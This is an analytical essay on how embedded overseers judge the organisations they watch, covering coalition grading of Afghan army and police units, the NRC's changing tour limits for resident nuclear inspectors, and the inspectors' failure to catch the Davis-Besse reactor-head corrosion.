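In Afghanistan, advisers' grades went into the Pentagon's reports to Congress, under three successive systems in eight years. From 2005 the coalition used the Capability Milestone system, which rated units from 1 (most capable) to 4 (least capable). Mentors graded each army battalion and police district every month. Police mentors used a structured checklist, while army mentors used a looser format and relied more on their own judgement. Officials described level 1 units as capable of independent operations. In March 2010, 34 of 150 army units and 15 of 130 police units were at level 1.

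SIGAR's *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010) was the first independent review of the grading system, and its auditors concluded that the grades overstated what units could do. In a year of monthly grades, 20 of the 51 army units that reached the top level dropped at least one level, as did 22 of the 31 police districts. Mentors in the north explained the police declines by saying that officers "will simply stop doing what we asked them to do" once the mentors leave. Units also lost trained men and had few ways to train replacements.

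Some of those falls may have come from a change of grader. Mentors served nine-month tours, so many units would have changed mentors during the year, and a newcomer may grade more strictly than someone leaving after months of work with a unit. SIGAR's figures don't separate this effect from real declines in the units.

When an army unit reached level 1, the coalition cut its mentoring to a minimum, and a police unit that reached level 1 lost its mentors altogether. Afghan units disliked the prospect of losing their mentors, who brought protection, so an Afghan commander had a reason to stay just below the top grade. American officials, however, needed top grades to show that they could hand over and leave. Because the coalition's own people awarded the grades, it is not surprising that the errors SIGAR emphasised were overstatements.

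In April 2010 the coalition introduced the Commander's Unit Assessment Tool. Advisers entered figures for staff and equipment, then graded the unit overall and in fourteen areas, explaining each grade in writing. SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014) found that the guidance did not make clear how much detail a grade needed, so some teams wrote far more than others and their grades were hard to compare. The command also renamed the levels four times in sixteen months, and the best grade ended up with the oddly worded name "independent with advisors".

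SIGAR judged that the standard for the overall grade stayed broadly the same through these changes, but some component standards did not. Under the September 2010 rules, an army unit needed more than 85 per cent of its authorised critical equipment to earn "effective with advisors" for equipment. From August 2011 it needed only 75 per cent, so a unit with 80 per cent could gain the grade without any more equipment. In April 2012 the Pentagon reported an increase in top-graded units, which GAO attributed partly to changed definitions, according to a news report quoted on the blog emptywheel. The blog's author has accused the planners of rewriting the criteria because they couldn't meet them. SIGAR's audit supports a milder charge of inconsistency and poor guidance, although the effect on Congress's picture of the war would have been much the same.

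Between January 2012 and July 2013 the number of army units with the top grade rose from 20 to 93. The number of unassessed units also rose, because coalition troops were leaving. The command then dropped the assessment tool, which its senior leaders found hard to read, inconsistently applied and not useful. Its replacement, the Regional ANSF Status Report, gave more weight to whether a unit could fight, but it graded brigades and regions rather than the individual battalions where earlier advisers had worked.

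### Attacks on advisers in 2012

Living and working beside a unit was supposed to give advisers influence and knowledge. In 2012 it became much more dangerous. Hajjar recounts that after word spread that Americans had burned Korans at a base in Afghanistan, riots and violence killed many people, including American advisers who had played no part in the burning. The coalition temporarily pulled its advisers out of the Kabul ministries. In September, after more attacks by Afghan soldiers and police on their foreign partners, the coalition began requiring a senior commander's approval for joint operations with Afghan units smaller than a battalion.

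If advisers need co-location to judge a unit, the quality of assessments should have fallen after September, but SIGAR's data can't show whether it did. Its auditors attributed the growth in unassessed units to the general withdrawal, which was already under way and continued throughout. The restriction also concerned small units, while the grades described battalions, so an adviser could still meet the battalion commander and grade his unit. He would have had fewer chances to watch a company on patrol and compare it with what the commander had told him. Losing those chances could make a grade less trustworthy even if the form was complete and the grade unchanged.

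Here the advisers' own side limited their access. Hajjar mentions that even at other times advisers sometimes had to work hard to get their commanders' permission to live on a counterpart's base or travel in his vehicles. A commander has good reason to refuse, because he is responsible for the advisers' lives. But refusing also reduces what they can find out, and the attacks would have made it harder for advisers to trust the people whose confidences they needed.

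### After the withdrawal from lower-level units

The coalition ended its combat mission in December 2014. The smaller force that stayed advised mainly at the ministries and army corps headquarters, so most battalions no longer had a foreign officer living with them. Officials had told SIGAR's auditors beforehand that they expected to know less about Afghan capabilities, depend more on Afghan data and have less confidence in the assessments as a whole. In 2013 the Interior Ministry chose nearly a hundred police candidates to study assessment methods in Turkey, but SIGAR found no plan for how the coalition would check what Afghan units reported about themselves.

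The problem is clearest in counts of soldiers and police. Suppose a battalion commander reports 600 men, but 450 turn up and he keeps the other 150 salaries. An adviser who lives on the base can count the men at morning parade, while an adviser at corps headquarters sees a roll of 600 names, supplied through officers who may share the money. Advisers in Vietnam had similarly depended on district chiefs when they graded hamlets, but most of those advisers were at least in the district.

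The presence of advisers did not guarantee an accurate count, however. In an earlier audit, while mentors were still working with police units, SIGAR found that sets of Interior Ministry records differed by 10 per cent, according to a commentary by the American Security Project. The ministry could not say how many people worked for its police force. A tenth of the 134,000 police planned at the time is more than 13,000 people. Mentors were scarce and many police districts went without a monthly assessment, which may be part of the reason. In Iraq, many commanders kept ghost soldiers on the payroll even though dozens of embedded advisers knew about them.

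In 2019 the American command got a better check on Afghan troop numbers when it stopped relying on the ministries' totals and began counting people enrolled in a biometric pay system. The recorded strength of the Afghan forces fell by tens of thousands. Some of the fall was probably due to real soldiers who had not yet enrolled, rather than to ghost soldiers. Even so, a gap of that size had been in the official figures for years, and it affected every estimate of how many Afghans could fight the Taliban. Biometric scans could confirm that a soldier existed, but American officials still depended largely on Afghan commanders to tell them whether his unit trained, obeyed orders or would hold its position.

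Contact with senior officials did not make up for this. SIGAR audited the advising of the defence and interior ministries from January 2015 to April 2018, and The Diplomat's *SIGAR's Advice on Afghanistan Advisers* (2018) treats the audit as further evidence that the war's goals were ill-defined and kept shifting. Without a stable goal, an adviser has little to measure a ministry against, even if he meets its officials often.

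In 2018 the Army created permanent adviser units, the Security Force Assistance Brigades, so that it would no longer have to break up combat brigades to find advisers. SIGAR later credited them with addressing a critical deficiency in the American approach. The brigades' advisers should be more experienced than those on the improvised teams. But Metz found that their training still discouraged them from attaching conditions to aid, and that the recommended reading still included T. E. Lawrence, now alongside Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*.

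## Nuclear resident inspectors and the limit on their tours

American military advisers needed their counterparts' goodwill, and their tours were too short for anyone to worry much about them staying too long. Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants have legal authority and may stay for years. The NRC, which employs them, has revised its policy several times on how many years an inspector should spend at one plant.

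### How the programme works

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began a trial of resident inspectors in June 1974, and the NRC finished it in October 1976. Callan (1997), then the NRC's executive director, described what followed in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, a paper for the agency's commissioners. The staff considered the trial a success, mainly because it made better use of inspectors' time. In 1977 they compared five arrangements: inspectors based in regional offices, living near the plants, on site full time, on site around the clock, and in the control room around the clock. They recommended full-time inspectors on site, and twenty started in fiscal year 1978. The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 sped up the expansion, according to Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*,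 and by 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector.

Inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the plant has fixed the problems its own staff recorded. According to the NRC, they also ask employees about safety concerns, and employees can bring them allegations. A technician worried about a valve therefore knows where to find someone outside the company, and the inspector can read the plant's records even if no one volunteers information.

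Each inspector answers to one of four regional offices, which also send specialists in subjects such as fire protection and radiation. The inspectors' assessments appear in public quarterly reports, and the NRC can take enforcement action over serious problems.

### Rules against becoming too close

In 1980 Congress raised the concern that inspectors might lose their objectivity through frequent contact with plant staff. The NRC replied that it would choose mature, experienced people, limit their tours, strengthen its code of conduct and keep them in frequent contact with regional supervisors. It also wanted at least two residents at every operating site, although it couldn't afford this at first. A second inspector probably helps, because a lone inspector's only daily colleagues would be the plant's employees.

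Inspectors usually live in the towns around their plants. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees, and they must tell their managers about any earlier relationship with the plant's staff or contractors. Avoiding plant employees socially must be hard in a small town where the plant is a large employer, and because the NRC only discourages such contact, much is left to the inspector's judgment.

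The NRC defines objectivity as having no bias for or against a plant. Its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* lists industry feedback as one reason for its policy, so the rules also respond to companies' complaints about inspectors.

The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) sets more detailed rules for the few plants that handle highly enriched uranium. Resident inspectors there must spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. A week is probably too short to weaken a friendship, but it lets an inspector compare how two plants work and notice habits that have come to seem normal. The NRC also expects at least 50 hours of inspection a year at each site on late nights, weekends and holidays, without a pattern the plant's staff could predict.

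An incoming inspector normally overlaps with the outgoing one for about three months, although the NRC accepts that a long handover is often impractical when an inspector leaves suddenly. Few advisers in Vietnam had such an overlap with their predecessors.

Senior officials can also become too close to the industry. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated a private meeting in August 2019 at which NRC managers and industry representatives discussed experiments on high-energy arc faults, violent electrical discharges that can start fires. The representatives asked the NRC to halt the experiments, supposedly because the procedures were inadequate, and a manager stopped them that day. The NRC later ran them under essentially the same procedures, and repeating the work cost about $377,000. Rotating inspectors at the plants would not have prevented this, because managers above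 them made the decision.

### Three years, five years and no limit

The first tour limit was three years. Mortgage rates and inflation were high at the time, so an inspector who had to sell one house and buy another could lose a lot of money, and many left. In 1981 the NRC raised the limit to five years and introduced a higher pay scale. It also asked Congress for help with moving costs, without success. In 1983 it estimated that the average inspector lost about $7,700 on a move.

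GAO recommended in November 1983 that the NRC drop mandatory moves. GAO thought there were better ways to preserve objectivity and that forced moves would drive out experienced people. It also found that an inspector typically needed one to two years to get to know a plant. The table shows how much of a tour remains if that takes two years.

| Length of tour | Years after learning the plant | Share of the tour |
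|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 | 33% |
| 5 years | 3 | 60% |
| 7 years | 5 | 71% |
| 10 years | 8 | 80% |

Each year added to a tour brings a smaller gain. Extending a tour from three years to five nearly doubles the useful share, while extending it from seven to ten adds nine percentage points. GAO's argument was therefore strong against the limits at the time, but it is a weaker reason for extending tours beyond seven years.

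The Commission accepted GAO's advice in January 1984 and stopped fixing the length of tours. An inspector's stay then depended on the agency's needs and the inspector's performance and continued objectivity. In 1988 NRC managers went back to a five-year maximum to protect objectivity, bring a fresh look to each plant and supply the regional offices and headquarters with experienced people. Callan writes that the managers had four more years of experience with the policy when they made this decision, but he doesn't report whether inspectors who had stayed longer had become more lenient.

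### The 1997 figures on experience

In March 1997 the commissioners asked for data on inspectors' experience and a discussion of how to balance experience against objectivity. Callan's paper compares two surveys of staff records. Most sites had a senior resident inspector and at least one resident inspector.

| Average years | April 1994 | November 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Residents: with the NRC | 5.37 | 5.13 |
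| Residents: in the resident programme | 3.01 | 2.66 |
| Residents: at current site | 1.79 | 1.36 |
| Senior residents: with the NRC | 10.31 | 9.84 |
| Senior residents: in the resident programme | 7.46 | 6.88 |
| Senior residents: at current site | 2.33 | 2.13 |

If every inspector stayed five years and arrivals were spread evenly, the average time on site at any moment would be two and a half years. Residents averaged little more than half of that, so many must have moved on long before reaching the limit, some of them to become senior residents. GAO estimated that the average resident in 1997 was still learning the plant and the average senior resident had only just finished doing so. The agency had a much more visible problem with inspectors who were too new than with inspectors who had stayed too long.

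Losses from the programme had also doubled. In fiscal year 1994, 19 inspectors left it, or 11 per cent. The number rose to 24, then 27, and then 39 in 1997, or 22.3 per cent. Of those 39, 22 moved to other NRC jobs and 17 left the agency, only one of them to retire. Ten of the 17 were senior residents, more than had left the agency in the previous three years combined.

The NRC had difficulty replacing them. Its recent job advertisements had drawn almost no applicants from inside the agency, so it often hired people with no NRC experience, many of whom had worked at nuclear plants. Trainees often went to a site within six months of joining and finished qualifying on the job, although the NRC had told Congress in 1980 that it would choose experienced inspectors. Recruiting from the industry may also affect inspectors' objectivity, as Veltrop and de Haan's survey of Dutch financial supervisors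 suggests.

Callan wrote that the five-year policy had contributed to objectivity, though he gave no data for this, and that a new inspector brought a fresh "set of eyes" to a plant. He also noted that managers still had to supervise their inspectors even with a limit on tours. His most useful comparison is with project managers, who handle a plant's licensing from headquarters. They also had a five-year maximum but could change plants without moving house. Residents usually had to move at the end of a tour, which made rotation expensive for them and for the agency.

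### Seven years and repeat tours

The NRC made the next change to save money. Its budget proposal for 1999 to 2001 suspended the five-year policy for two years, which would save $1.75 million, and suggested treating the suspension as a pilot for longer stays. The staff began phasing in a seven-year limit and told the commissioners that they were working out how to assess its effects. The Commission issued further instructions in an April 1998 memorandum, which the NRC's *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024) lists as non-public. Seven years became the standing limit.

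In 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed its reactor inspection manual so that senior managers could send an inspector back to the same plant for another tour without a posting elsewhere in between. Managers were to consider factors such as whether other qualified candidates were available and whether the plant's senior leadership had changed. Two consecutive tours could now in principle last fourteen years, although the NRC's separate chapter on objectivity still gave a maximum of seven.

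The NRC's Inspector General investigated a complaint about an inspector who served a tour at one plant, spent several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving its operator, and then became resident inspector at a neighbouring plant run by the same company. The investigators found no breach of policy, because managers had considered the relevant factors and could reasonably approve the posting. But they judged the guidance inconsistent and warned that the inconsistency could undermine the perceived integrity of the NRC's oversight.

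The leadership factor makes some sense, because a returning inspector has fewer old friends to protect if the plant has replaced its senior managers. But new managers don't help if the inspector has stopped noticing the plant's unusual practices. A shortage of other candidates has nothing to do with objectivity.

### The extension to ten years

By 2024 the commissioners were worried about recruitment. In *Staff Requirements*, the Commission's secretary, Safford (2024), passed on their order for a yearly report on the health of the programme. It was to cover turnover, the number and experience of applicants, inspectors serving beyond their limit, and the cost of temporary cover. The commissioners also wanted a new survey of how other federal agencies recruit and keep people in similar jobs.

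The NRC staff's answer was *Benchmarking*, which compares the programme with five employers and concludes that "No other agencies were concerned with objectivity". This is the main evidence on objectivity offered around the time of the decision, but it is weak. The State Department's diplomats and the Navy's criminal investigators do quite different work from plant inspectors, and the investigators' tour limits exist to fill unpopular overseas posts. The Department of Agriculture sets no limit for its food inspectors, but most move to other jobs in the department after four years.

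The Department of Energy and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small agency that oversees safety at the department's nuclear sites, are better comparisons. Most of the department's on-site representatives spend their whole careers at one facility. The board dropped its tour limit in 2022 because it judged that objectivity was not a concern when weighed against the need to keep posts filled. Neither agency seems to have checked whether long-serving staff report less, so their lack of concern doesn't show that long stays are harmless. The survey also left out bank supervisors, some of whom rotate examiners to protect objectivity.

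The survey gives some reason to doubt that longer tours will solve the recruitment problem. The Department of Energy has no tour limit and still can't fill all its posts, so it has hired contractors to complete the work.

The NRC staff recommended raising the limit to ten years, the third of several options in a paper that the NRC's *Commission Papers (SECY) for 2025* (2025) dates to 21 May 2025. Commissioner Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, voted for the change in June. He argued that making inspectors move at least every seven years made posts harder to fill, and did not mention objectivity. On 16 September Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded the Commission's approval of the extension "to address the continued difficulty in staffing". Neither the decision nor Hanson's vote describes the other options.

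Extending the limit from seven years to ten prevents at most about five vacancies a year. The programme had 119 inspectors at 57 locations at the time of the survey. If they all stayed until the limit, about 17 would leave each year under a seven-year rule and about 12 under a ten-year rule. The actual difference is smaller because many inspectors leave early for promotion or other work. The extension may do more by attracting people who would refuse a job that uproots their family every seven years, but how many such people exist is unknown.

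The Commission approved other measures along with the extension. The NRC may now recruit people with general physical science backgrounds as well as engineers, and may count relevant experience regardless of when the applicant gained it. Inspectors who finish a tour can also work remotely full time for up to three years before they have to move. The remote work option seems better designed than the extension, because it spares a family an immediate move without adding to the inspector's time at the plant.

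The commissioners also told the staff to assess, "after an appropriate amount of time", how the changes had affected recruitment and retention. They did not ask whether inspectors in their ninth year find or report as much as those in their fourth. The NRC added the ten-year limit to its manual for fuel plants in June 2026, along with the week at another site as a safeguard for objectivity. For reactors, the list of manual chapters that the NRC (2026) published in July still showed the March 2025 edition of the objectivity chapter, which predates the decision by six months.

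### Vacancies, workload and inspectors' own views

Seven resident offices fell below 90 per cent staffed in 2025, an improvement on earlier years, according to Aird's (2026) *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*. If the measure counts days with a post empty, an office of two would fall below 90 per cent once one post had been empty for about ten weeks. In June 2025, during a hiring freeze, the NRC was advertising for senior residents at seven sites, and about 10.8 per cent of the agency's staff were leaving each year.

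Leaving a resident inspector's post empty is certain to do harm, because nobody is there to hear a technician's doubts and a temporary replacement doesn't know the plant. Keeping an inspector for an eighth, ninth and tenth year might do harm, so the Commission had a reasonable case for accepting that risk where the post would otherwise be empty. A longer limit is harder to justify at sites that have no trouble finding candidates, especially since the NRC already had a way to grant individual extensions.

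Lochbaum reported that, in the Inspector General's 2014 survey of resident inspectors, 88 per cent thought they had good continuity in their positions. Only 52 per cent said they received timely, high-quality technical support on regulatory questions, and 20 per cent couldn't easily find the right person at headquarters to ask. An inspector without that help may have to rely on the plant's own engineers to explain a problem, which gives the company more influence over how the inspector understands it. The results Lochbaum published don't measure objectivity. The NRC's form for departing inspectors comes closer to doing so, since one of the reasons they can tick is that management promotes the industry over adequate safety.

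Other changes since the 2025 decision will make residents more important. In February 2026 staff proposed cutting direct inspection hours by 38 per cent, and the Commission has since told the NRC to train residents for some work that visiting specialists now do. One engineering team inspection will take place every three years instead of annually. Nilsen (*Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, CNN, 2026) reported that officials did not expect the cuts to affect inspectors based at the plants. But visiting specialists, who have not spent years with a plant's staff, can notice what a resident has missed or excused. The NRC is reducing that check while allowing residents to stay longer.

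### Whether anyone has tested the limit

The NRC has apparently never published a test of its tour limit against inspection results. Each version of the limit (three years, five, none, five, seven and ten) has rested on judgements about human nature, moving costs and recruitment. The agency's indicators for the programme record vacancies, turnover, time at the site and exceptions to the limit, but none compares an inspector's tenure with what they found. A reactor oversight measure called "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience" got a red rating for 2025, which Aird attributes to that year's government shutdown. Judging by its title, it tracks whether inspectors gain experience beyond their own plant, which is a safeguard, but it can't show whether their reports are impartial.

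The NRC has most of the data for a better test. It records when each inspector arrived at a site, and the inspection reports are public. An analyst could follow the number and seriousness of findings at the same plant through an inspector's second, fifth and seventh years, and after a successor arrives. If newcomers regularly report faults that had existed for years, the previous inspector probably overlooked or tolerated them. If findings drop after a handover and recover two years later, lost knowledge is probably the larger problem.

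The results would need careful interpretation, because fewer findings late in a tour could mean either that an inspector had become more lenient or that the plant had fixed the faults they reported earlier. Comparing the inspector's findings with those of visiting teams at the same plant would help to show which, though there will be fewer such visits. Inspectors also write their reports differently. The Inspector General sampled reports from all four regions and found that the level of detail was inconsistent and the rules on which documents to list were unclear. With 119 inspectors, few of whom reach the limit, it could take years to detect anything but a large effect.

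Inspectors who were allowed to stay beyond seven years under the old rule could serve as a first comparison group, but managers chose them individually, perhaps because they were good at the job. The first inspectors to benefit fully from the new limit will complete ten years in about 2028. A review designed before then could record how they worked under both the old rule and the new one.

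## The corrosion at the Davis-Besse reactor

The NRC has not tested whether long-serving inspectors find less, but investigators have reconstructed in detail how its resident inspectors missed one serious problem. In March 2002, contractors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Oak Harbor, Ohio, were repairing a cracked tube in the lid of the reactor vessel, known as the vessel head, when the tube tipped sideways. More than six inches of steel should have held it upright, but the plant's staff found a cavity beside it that went through the steel.

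*Davis-Besse* (Arora, 2013) reproduces a December 2002 inquiry by the NRC's inspector general, which described a hole in the reactor's head about 5 inches long, 4 to 5 inches wide and 6 inches deep. While the plant was running, only the head's stainless-steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, had kept the reactor's cooling water in, and it was not designed to bear that pressure. If it had burst, the reactor could have lost water faster than the plant could replace it, and the fuel could have melted. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. According to CBS News, the NRC maintained at the time that the damage had not posed a safety threat, and inspectors found a second cavity, 1¾ inches deep, two weeks later.

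### How the hole formed

The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but corrodes ordinary steel. The lining protects the underside of the head. The control rods pass through the head inside 69 tubes, called nozzles. If a nozzle cracks, water can seep onto the bare steel on top. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, from September 2002, attributes most of the damage to a long crack in nozzle 3 and puts the start of the corrosion at about 1996. Nuclear Engineering International reported that an earlier NRC team had found evidence of corrosion from at least 1998.

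Losing 6.63 inches of steel in six years averages just over an inch a year. But tests had shown that acid from a leaking nozzle could remove about 4 inches a year, fast enough to form the whole cavity in 20 months. The plant ran for longer than that between its refuelling shutdown in spring 2000 and February 2002. It is therefore uncertain whether a deep hole existed in 2000, though there were already many signs of a leak.

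### The signs of a leak

The NRC allowed a plant to lose up to one gallon of reactor water a minute from unidentified sources. Davis-Besse normally lost less than 0.1 gallons a minute, but the figure rose about tenfold in late 1998 and peaked at 0.8 in 1999. Boric acid from the leaking water coated the air coolers in the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor. Staff cleaned the coolers 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999. The acid also clogged the filters of the radiation monitors meant to detect leaks, and staff went from changing the filters monthly to changing them weekly, and at times daily. From May 1999 a reddish-brown material collected on the filters. A laboratory identified it as rust (iron oxide), probably from "a very small steam leak".

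The plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, had two explanations for the leak. In October 1998 it had altered some pipework so that leakage from safety valves escaped into the building, and the bolted joints above the vessel head had often leaked before. In May 1999 the company restored the pipework and inspected the joints, which were not leaking. The leak shrank, but only to between 0.1 and 0.3 gallons a minute, and staff had to clean the coolers eleven more times before the 2002 shutdown. By the summer of 1999 neither explanation accounted for the remaining leak, and steel was still rusting somewhere in the building.

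Deposits were also building up on the head. During the refuelling shutdowns of 1996, 1998 and 2000, staff inspected it by pushing a video camera through small openings near its edge. In 1996 an engineer recorded rust-coloured deposits and wrote that the camera could reach only 50 to 60 per cent of the surface. The company closed his report nearly three years later, partly because it assumed that dry boric acid would do no harm. It treated cleaning the head as routine decontamination, let the shutdown schedule influence how much staff cleaned, and left some of the deposits in place at each shutdown.

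By April 2000 there was far more boron on the reactor head. On the videotape, the people inspecting it sound astonished and speak of "mountains" of boron. Staff filed Condition Report 2000-0782, one of the forms on which the plant logged its own faults. The report described red and brown deposits, up to an inch and a half thick, that had run out of the openings. It estimated the total at 15 gallons and included photographs. Staff then washed the head with pressurised hot water but again left deposits near the centre.

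### Who saw what

| When | Evidence | Who at the NRC knew of it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1998 to May 1999 | Rising leakage, 17 cleanings of the coolers | Resident inspectors, their supervisor, one project manager at headquarters |
| From May 1999 | Rust on the monitor filters | Resident inspectors and their supervisor |
| April 2000 | Condition Report 2000-0782 | Both resident inspectors, possibly a visiting inspector |
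| February 2001 | A one-line summary of that report | A visiting team, which did not select it for review |
| Autumn 2001 | The company's account of its past inspections | Headquarters staff |

The senior resident inspector told the task force that he had known about boric acid on the head at the start of the 2000 shutdown. He remembered white crystals but nothing to suggest a large amount, and he wasn't certain which condition report he had read. He did not follow up or tell his supervisor.

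In 2003 the inspector general carried out a second inquiry, into the NRC's oversight during that shutdown. Collins (2004), in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, lists its findings alongside the agency's replies. One finding was that both resident inspectors had reviewed Condition Report 2000-0782 without recognising its significance. GAO also printed a photograph of rust and boric acid on the head that, according to its caption, was shown to the resident inspector during the shutdown. The photograph is hard to reconcile with his memory of white crystals. He may have been thinking of a second condition report from the same shutdown, whose description doesn't mention rust, or his memory may have been wrong after two years.

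Disclosure to the resident inspectors, one of the four steps that bad news must pass, therefore worked. They had the condition report, and nobody had hidden the clogged filters or the dirty coolers. The critical failure was in recognition, another of the steps. The task force listed three facts that together pointed to a leaking nozzle: a persistent leak that the company could not locate, steel corroding from an unknown cause, and deposits, present on the head at three successive shutdowns, that leaking joints could not explain. It concluded that the resident inspectors knew most or all of this by spring 2000, but nobody put the facts together.

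Reporting failed for the deposits on the head but worked for the leak. Inspectors discussed the leakage in five consecutive reports in 1999, and recorded in the last that the company would search for the source at the next shutdown. Their supervisor noted the coolers and filters many times in a logbook over about three years.

The supervisor said that he normally raised such matters at the region's daily meeting, but most senior managers didn't recall hearing about them. The inspector general concluded that the information never reached the other regional managers (Bell, 2004, *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*). Both accounts may be partly right, because a manager can easily forget an item about air coolers in a daily meeting that covers sixteen sites. Either way, the region sent nobody to check whether the company had carried out its promised search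 in 2000, and the search seems to have been no more than the usual inspection.

Headquarters knew even less. In November 1999 it relaxed the plant's requirements for the radiation monitors, and the project manager handling the request didn't know that rust and boric acid were fouling them, although the resident inspectors did.

### The decision to let the plant keep running

In August 2001, after other plants had found dangerous cracks around their nozzles, the NRC asked the twelve most susceptible plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown in March 2002. All six plants of similar design had found cracks, so NRC headquarters staff thought Davis-Besse probably had them too, and they drafted an order to shut it down.

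The company then offered to stop on 16 February and to take some precautions in the meantime. At a staff meeting, three people still voted for the order. A manager then asked only whether a serious accident was likely before 16 February. Everyone agreed that it was not, and the NRC dropped the order. In the inquiry that Arora reproduces, the inspector general found that the delay was largely due to a wish to spare the company expense. The NRC's chairman sharply criticised the report, according to ENR.

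The inspector general also found that staff had come to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting a plant, although the law required only a lack of reasonable assurance that it was safe. Headquarters strongly suspected leaking nozzles but had no physical evidence from Davis-Besse. The resident inspectors had seen some eighteen months earlier but had not understood it. Condition Report 2000-0782 might not have revealed the cavity, since the staff were worried about cracks and hardly considered corrosion of the head. But it would have strengthened the case that a nozzle was leaking, and the plant's licence did not allow it to run with such a leak.

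### Weighing the explanations

Inspection staffing was poor when the signs first appeared. From November 1998 to October 1999, Davis-Besse had one resident inspector instead of two. The NRC spent 1,422 inspection hours there in 1999, compared with an average of 2,558 at single-reactor plants in the region. Two successive recruits started work at the site before they had qualified as inspectors, and none of the inspectors the task force interviewed had been trained in boric acid corrosion.

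These shortages help explain why nobody pursued the leak in 1999, but they are a weaker explanation for April 2000. By then the senior resident had been at the plant for at least seventeen months, within the one to two years that GAO thought an inspector needed to learn a plant. He had also spent part of the previous year investigating a valve at Davis-Besse after boric acid corroded its nuts. The NRC's introduction of a new inspection system during that shutdown was still a distraction, and the post of regional engineer supporting the site was vacant.

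Trust in the plant explains more. Nearly everyone the task force interviewed in the region considered Davis-Besse a good performer. The senior resident assumed that the company would deal with the deposits because he had reviewed its corrosion programme favourably after the valve incident. In December 1998 an inspector had to prompt the company to look for corrosion under another valve's insulation, where staff then found a larger leak. The NRC's inspection report still praised the company's response. A good rating also reduced inspection hours, which gave inspectors fewer chances to find anything that would lower the rating.

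This trust doesn't seem to have depended on personal rapport. The task force's account doesn't suggest that the inspector was protecting friends, and managers who rarely saw the plant thought equally well of it. No senior regional manager visited in 1998, and none from the division in charge of the resident inspectors visited between July 1999 and February 2002. Their confidence came mostly from past ratings, so rotating inspectors more often would probably not have changed it.

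The company also gave the NRC a misleading picture. In April 2001 it told a commissioner that staff had cleaned and inspected the head at previous shutdowns and found no leaks, although they had only partly cleaned it. That autumn it showed headquarters staff still images of nozzles clear of deposits, and its written answers about past inspections didn't match its own videotapes. A former manager said he had told the NRC that some deposits remained, and the company acknowledged in its slides that deposits would hide some nozzles, but didn't describe their amount or colour. The task force thought that accurate information in autumn 2001 might have led the NRC to the damage a few months sooner. The company's statements therefore can't explain why the NRC didn't find the damage in earlier years, when the resident inspectors could consult the company's records.

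Bell blames poor communication within the NRC for the inspectors' failure to understand the condition report. He argues that they would have recognised the report's importance if headquarters had told them about its work on leaks and corrosion at other plants. That would probably have helped, but it may not have been enough. FirstEnergy had trained and tested some of its own staff on reading red or brown deposits as a sign of corroding steel, and some of them still did not understand what the deposits meant. Inspectors who already believe that a company has a problem under control have less reason to apply their training.

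### What daily presence added

The resident inspectors lived near the plant and worked there every day, so they had access to evidence that nobody at headquarters had. They visited the containment building seven times during each of the 1998 and 2000 shutdowns, which was within the range at the other plants the task force checked. They could also have asked to see the videotape, on which the plant's own staff were amazed by the deposits. But being on site did not give them a reason to ask. The leak had been going on for more than a year, it stayed below the legal limit, and the company always offered a plausible cause. Cleaning the coolers had become so routine that staff scheduled other jobs around it.

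But visitors did no better. A specialist examined welds on the head in the same week in 2000 that staff filmed the deposits, and later recalled nothing unusual. The visiting team in 2001 passed over the condition report because the summary on its list mentioned boric acid but not its colour or quantity. The suspicion that finally led to the discovery came from headquarters staff who compared Davis-Besse with similar plants. The resident inspectors needed that comparison to see why the deposits mattered, and the headquarters staff needed the photographs.

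### What the NRC changed

The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page. The staffing recommendations were to set minimum levels for resident inspectors and to remind regional managers to visit plants. The NRC's yearly figures on vacancies at resident offices now serve the first purpose, although offices still fall short.

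The changes to training were modest. Collins describes modules that inspectors read and signed, one on boric acid corrosion and another on keeping a questioning attitude, which used the loss of the space shuttle Columbia as an example. The changes to inspection seem more useful. Inspectors must now examine three to six of a plant's recorded problems in depth each year, and resident inspectors must review trends every six months. A trend review might have brought together the evidence from the coolers, the filters and the deposits on the head. The NRC also ordered the operators of similar reactors to inspect their vessel heads, so finding such damage no longer depended on a resident inspector's curiosity.

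Bell objected in February 2004 that these measures dealt mainly with boric acid and did not address the broader communication failures. He wanted specific guidance on how headquarters and the regions should share information. His criticism seems fair for the training modules but less so for the trend reviews, which Collins expected to carry concerns up through the NRC's management.

The NRC's replies from that time record whether each measure was complete, not whether inspectors became better at recognising problems. The first trend reviews were not due until June 2004. Later safety records can't easily settle the question, because the mandatory head inspections would catch this kind of corrosion even if resident inspectors had learned nothing. A more direct test would be to mix old condition reports, including the one from April 2000, with routine ones and see which ones today's inspectors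 choose to follow up.

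## New York Fed supervisors inside the large banks

Examiners at the largest American banks, like resident inspectors at nuclear plants, work on site all year. Most come from two agencies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the holding companies that own them and delegates the daily work to its regional Reserve Banks. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, or New York Fed, supervises the most large firms. In 2017 it supervised nine of the thirteen firms in a special Federal Reserve programme for some of the largest financial firms, according to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017).

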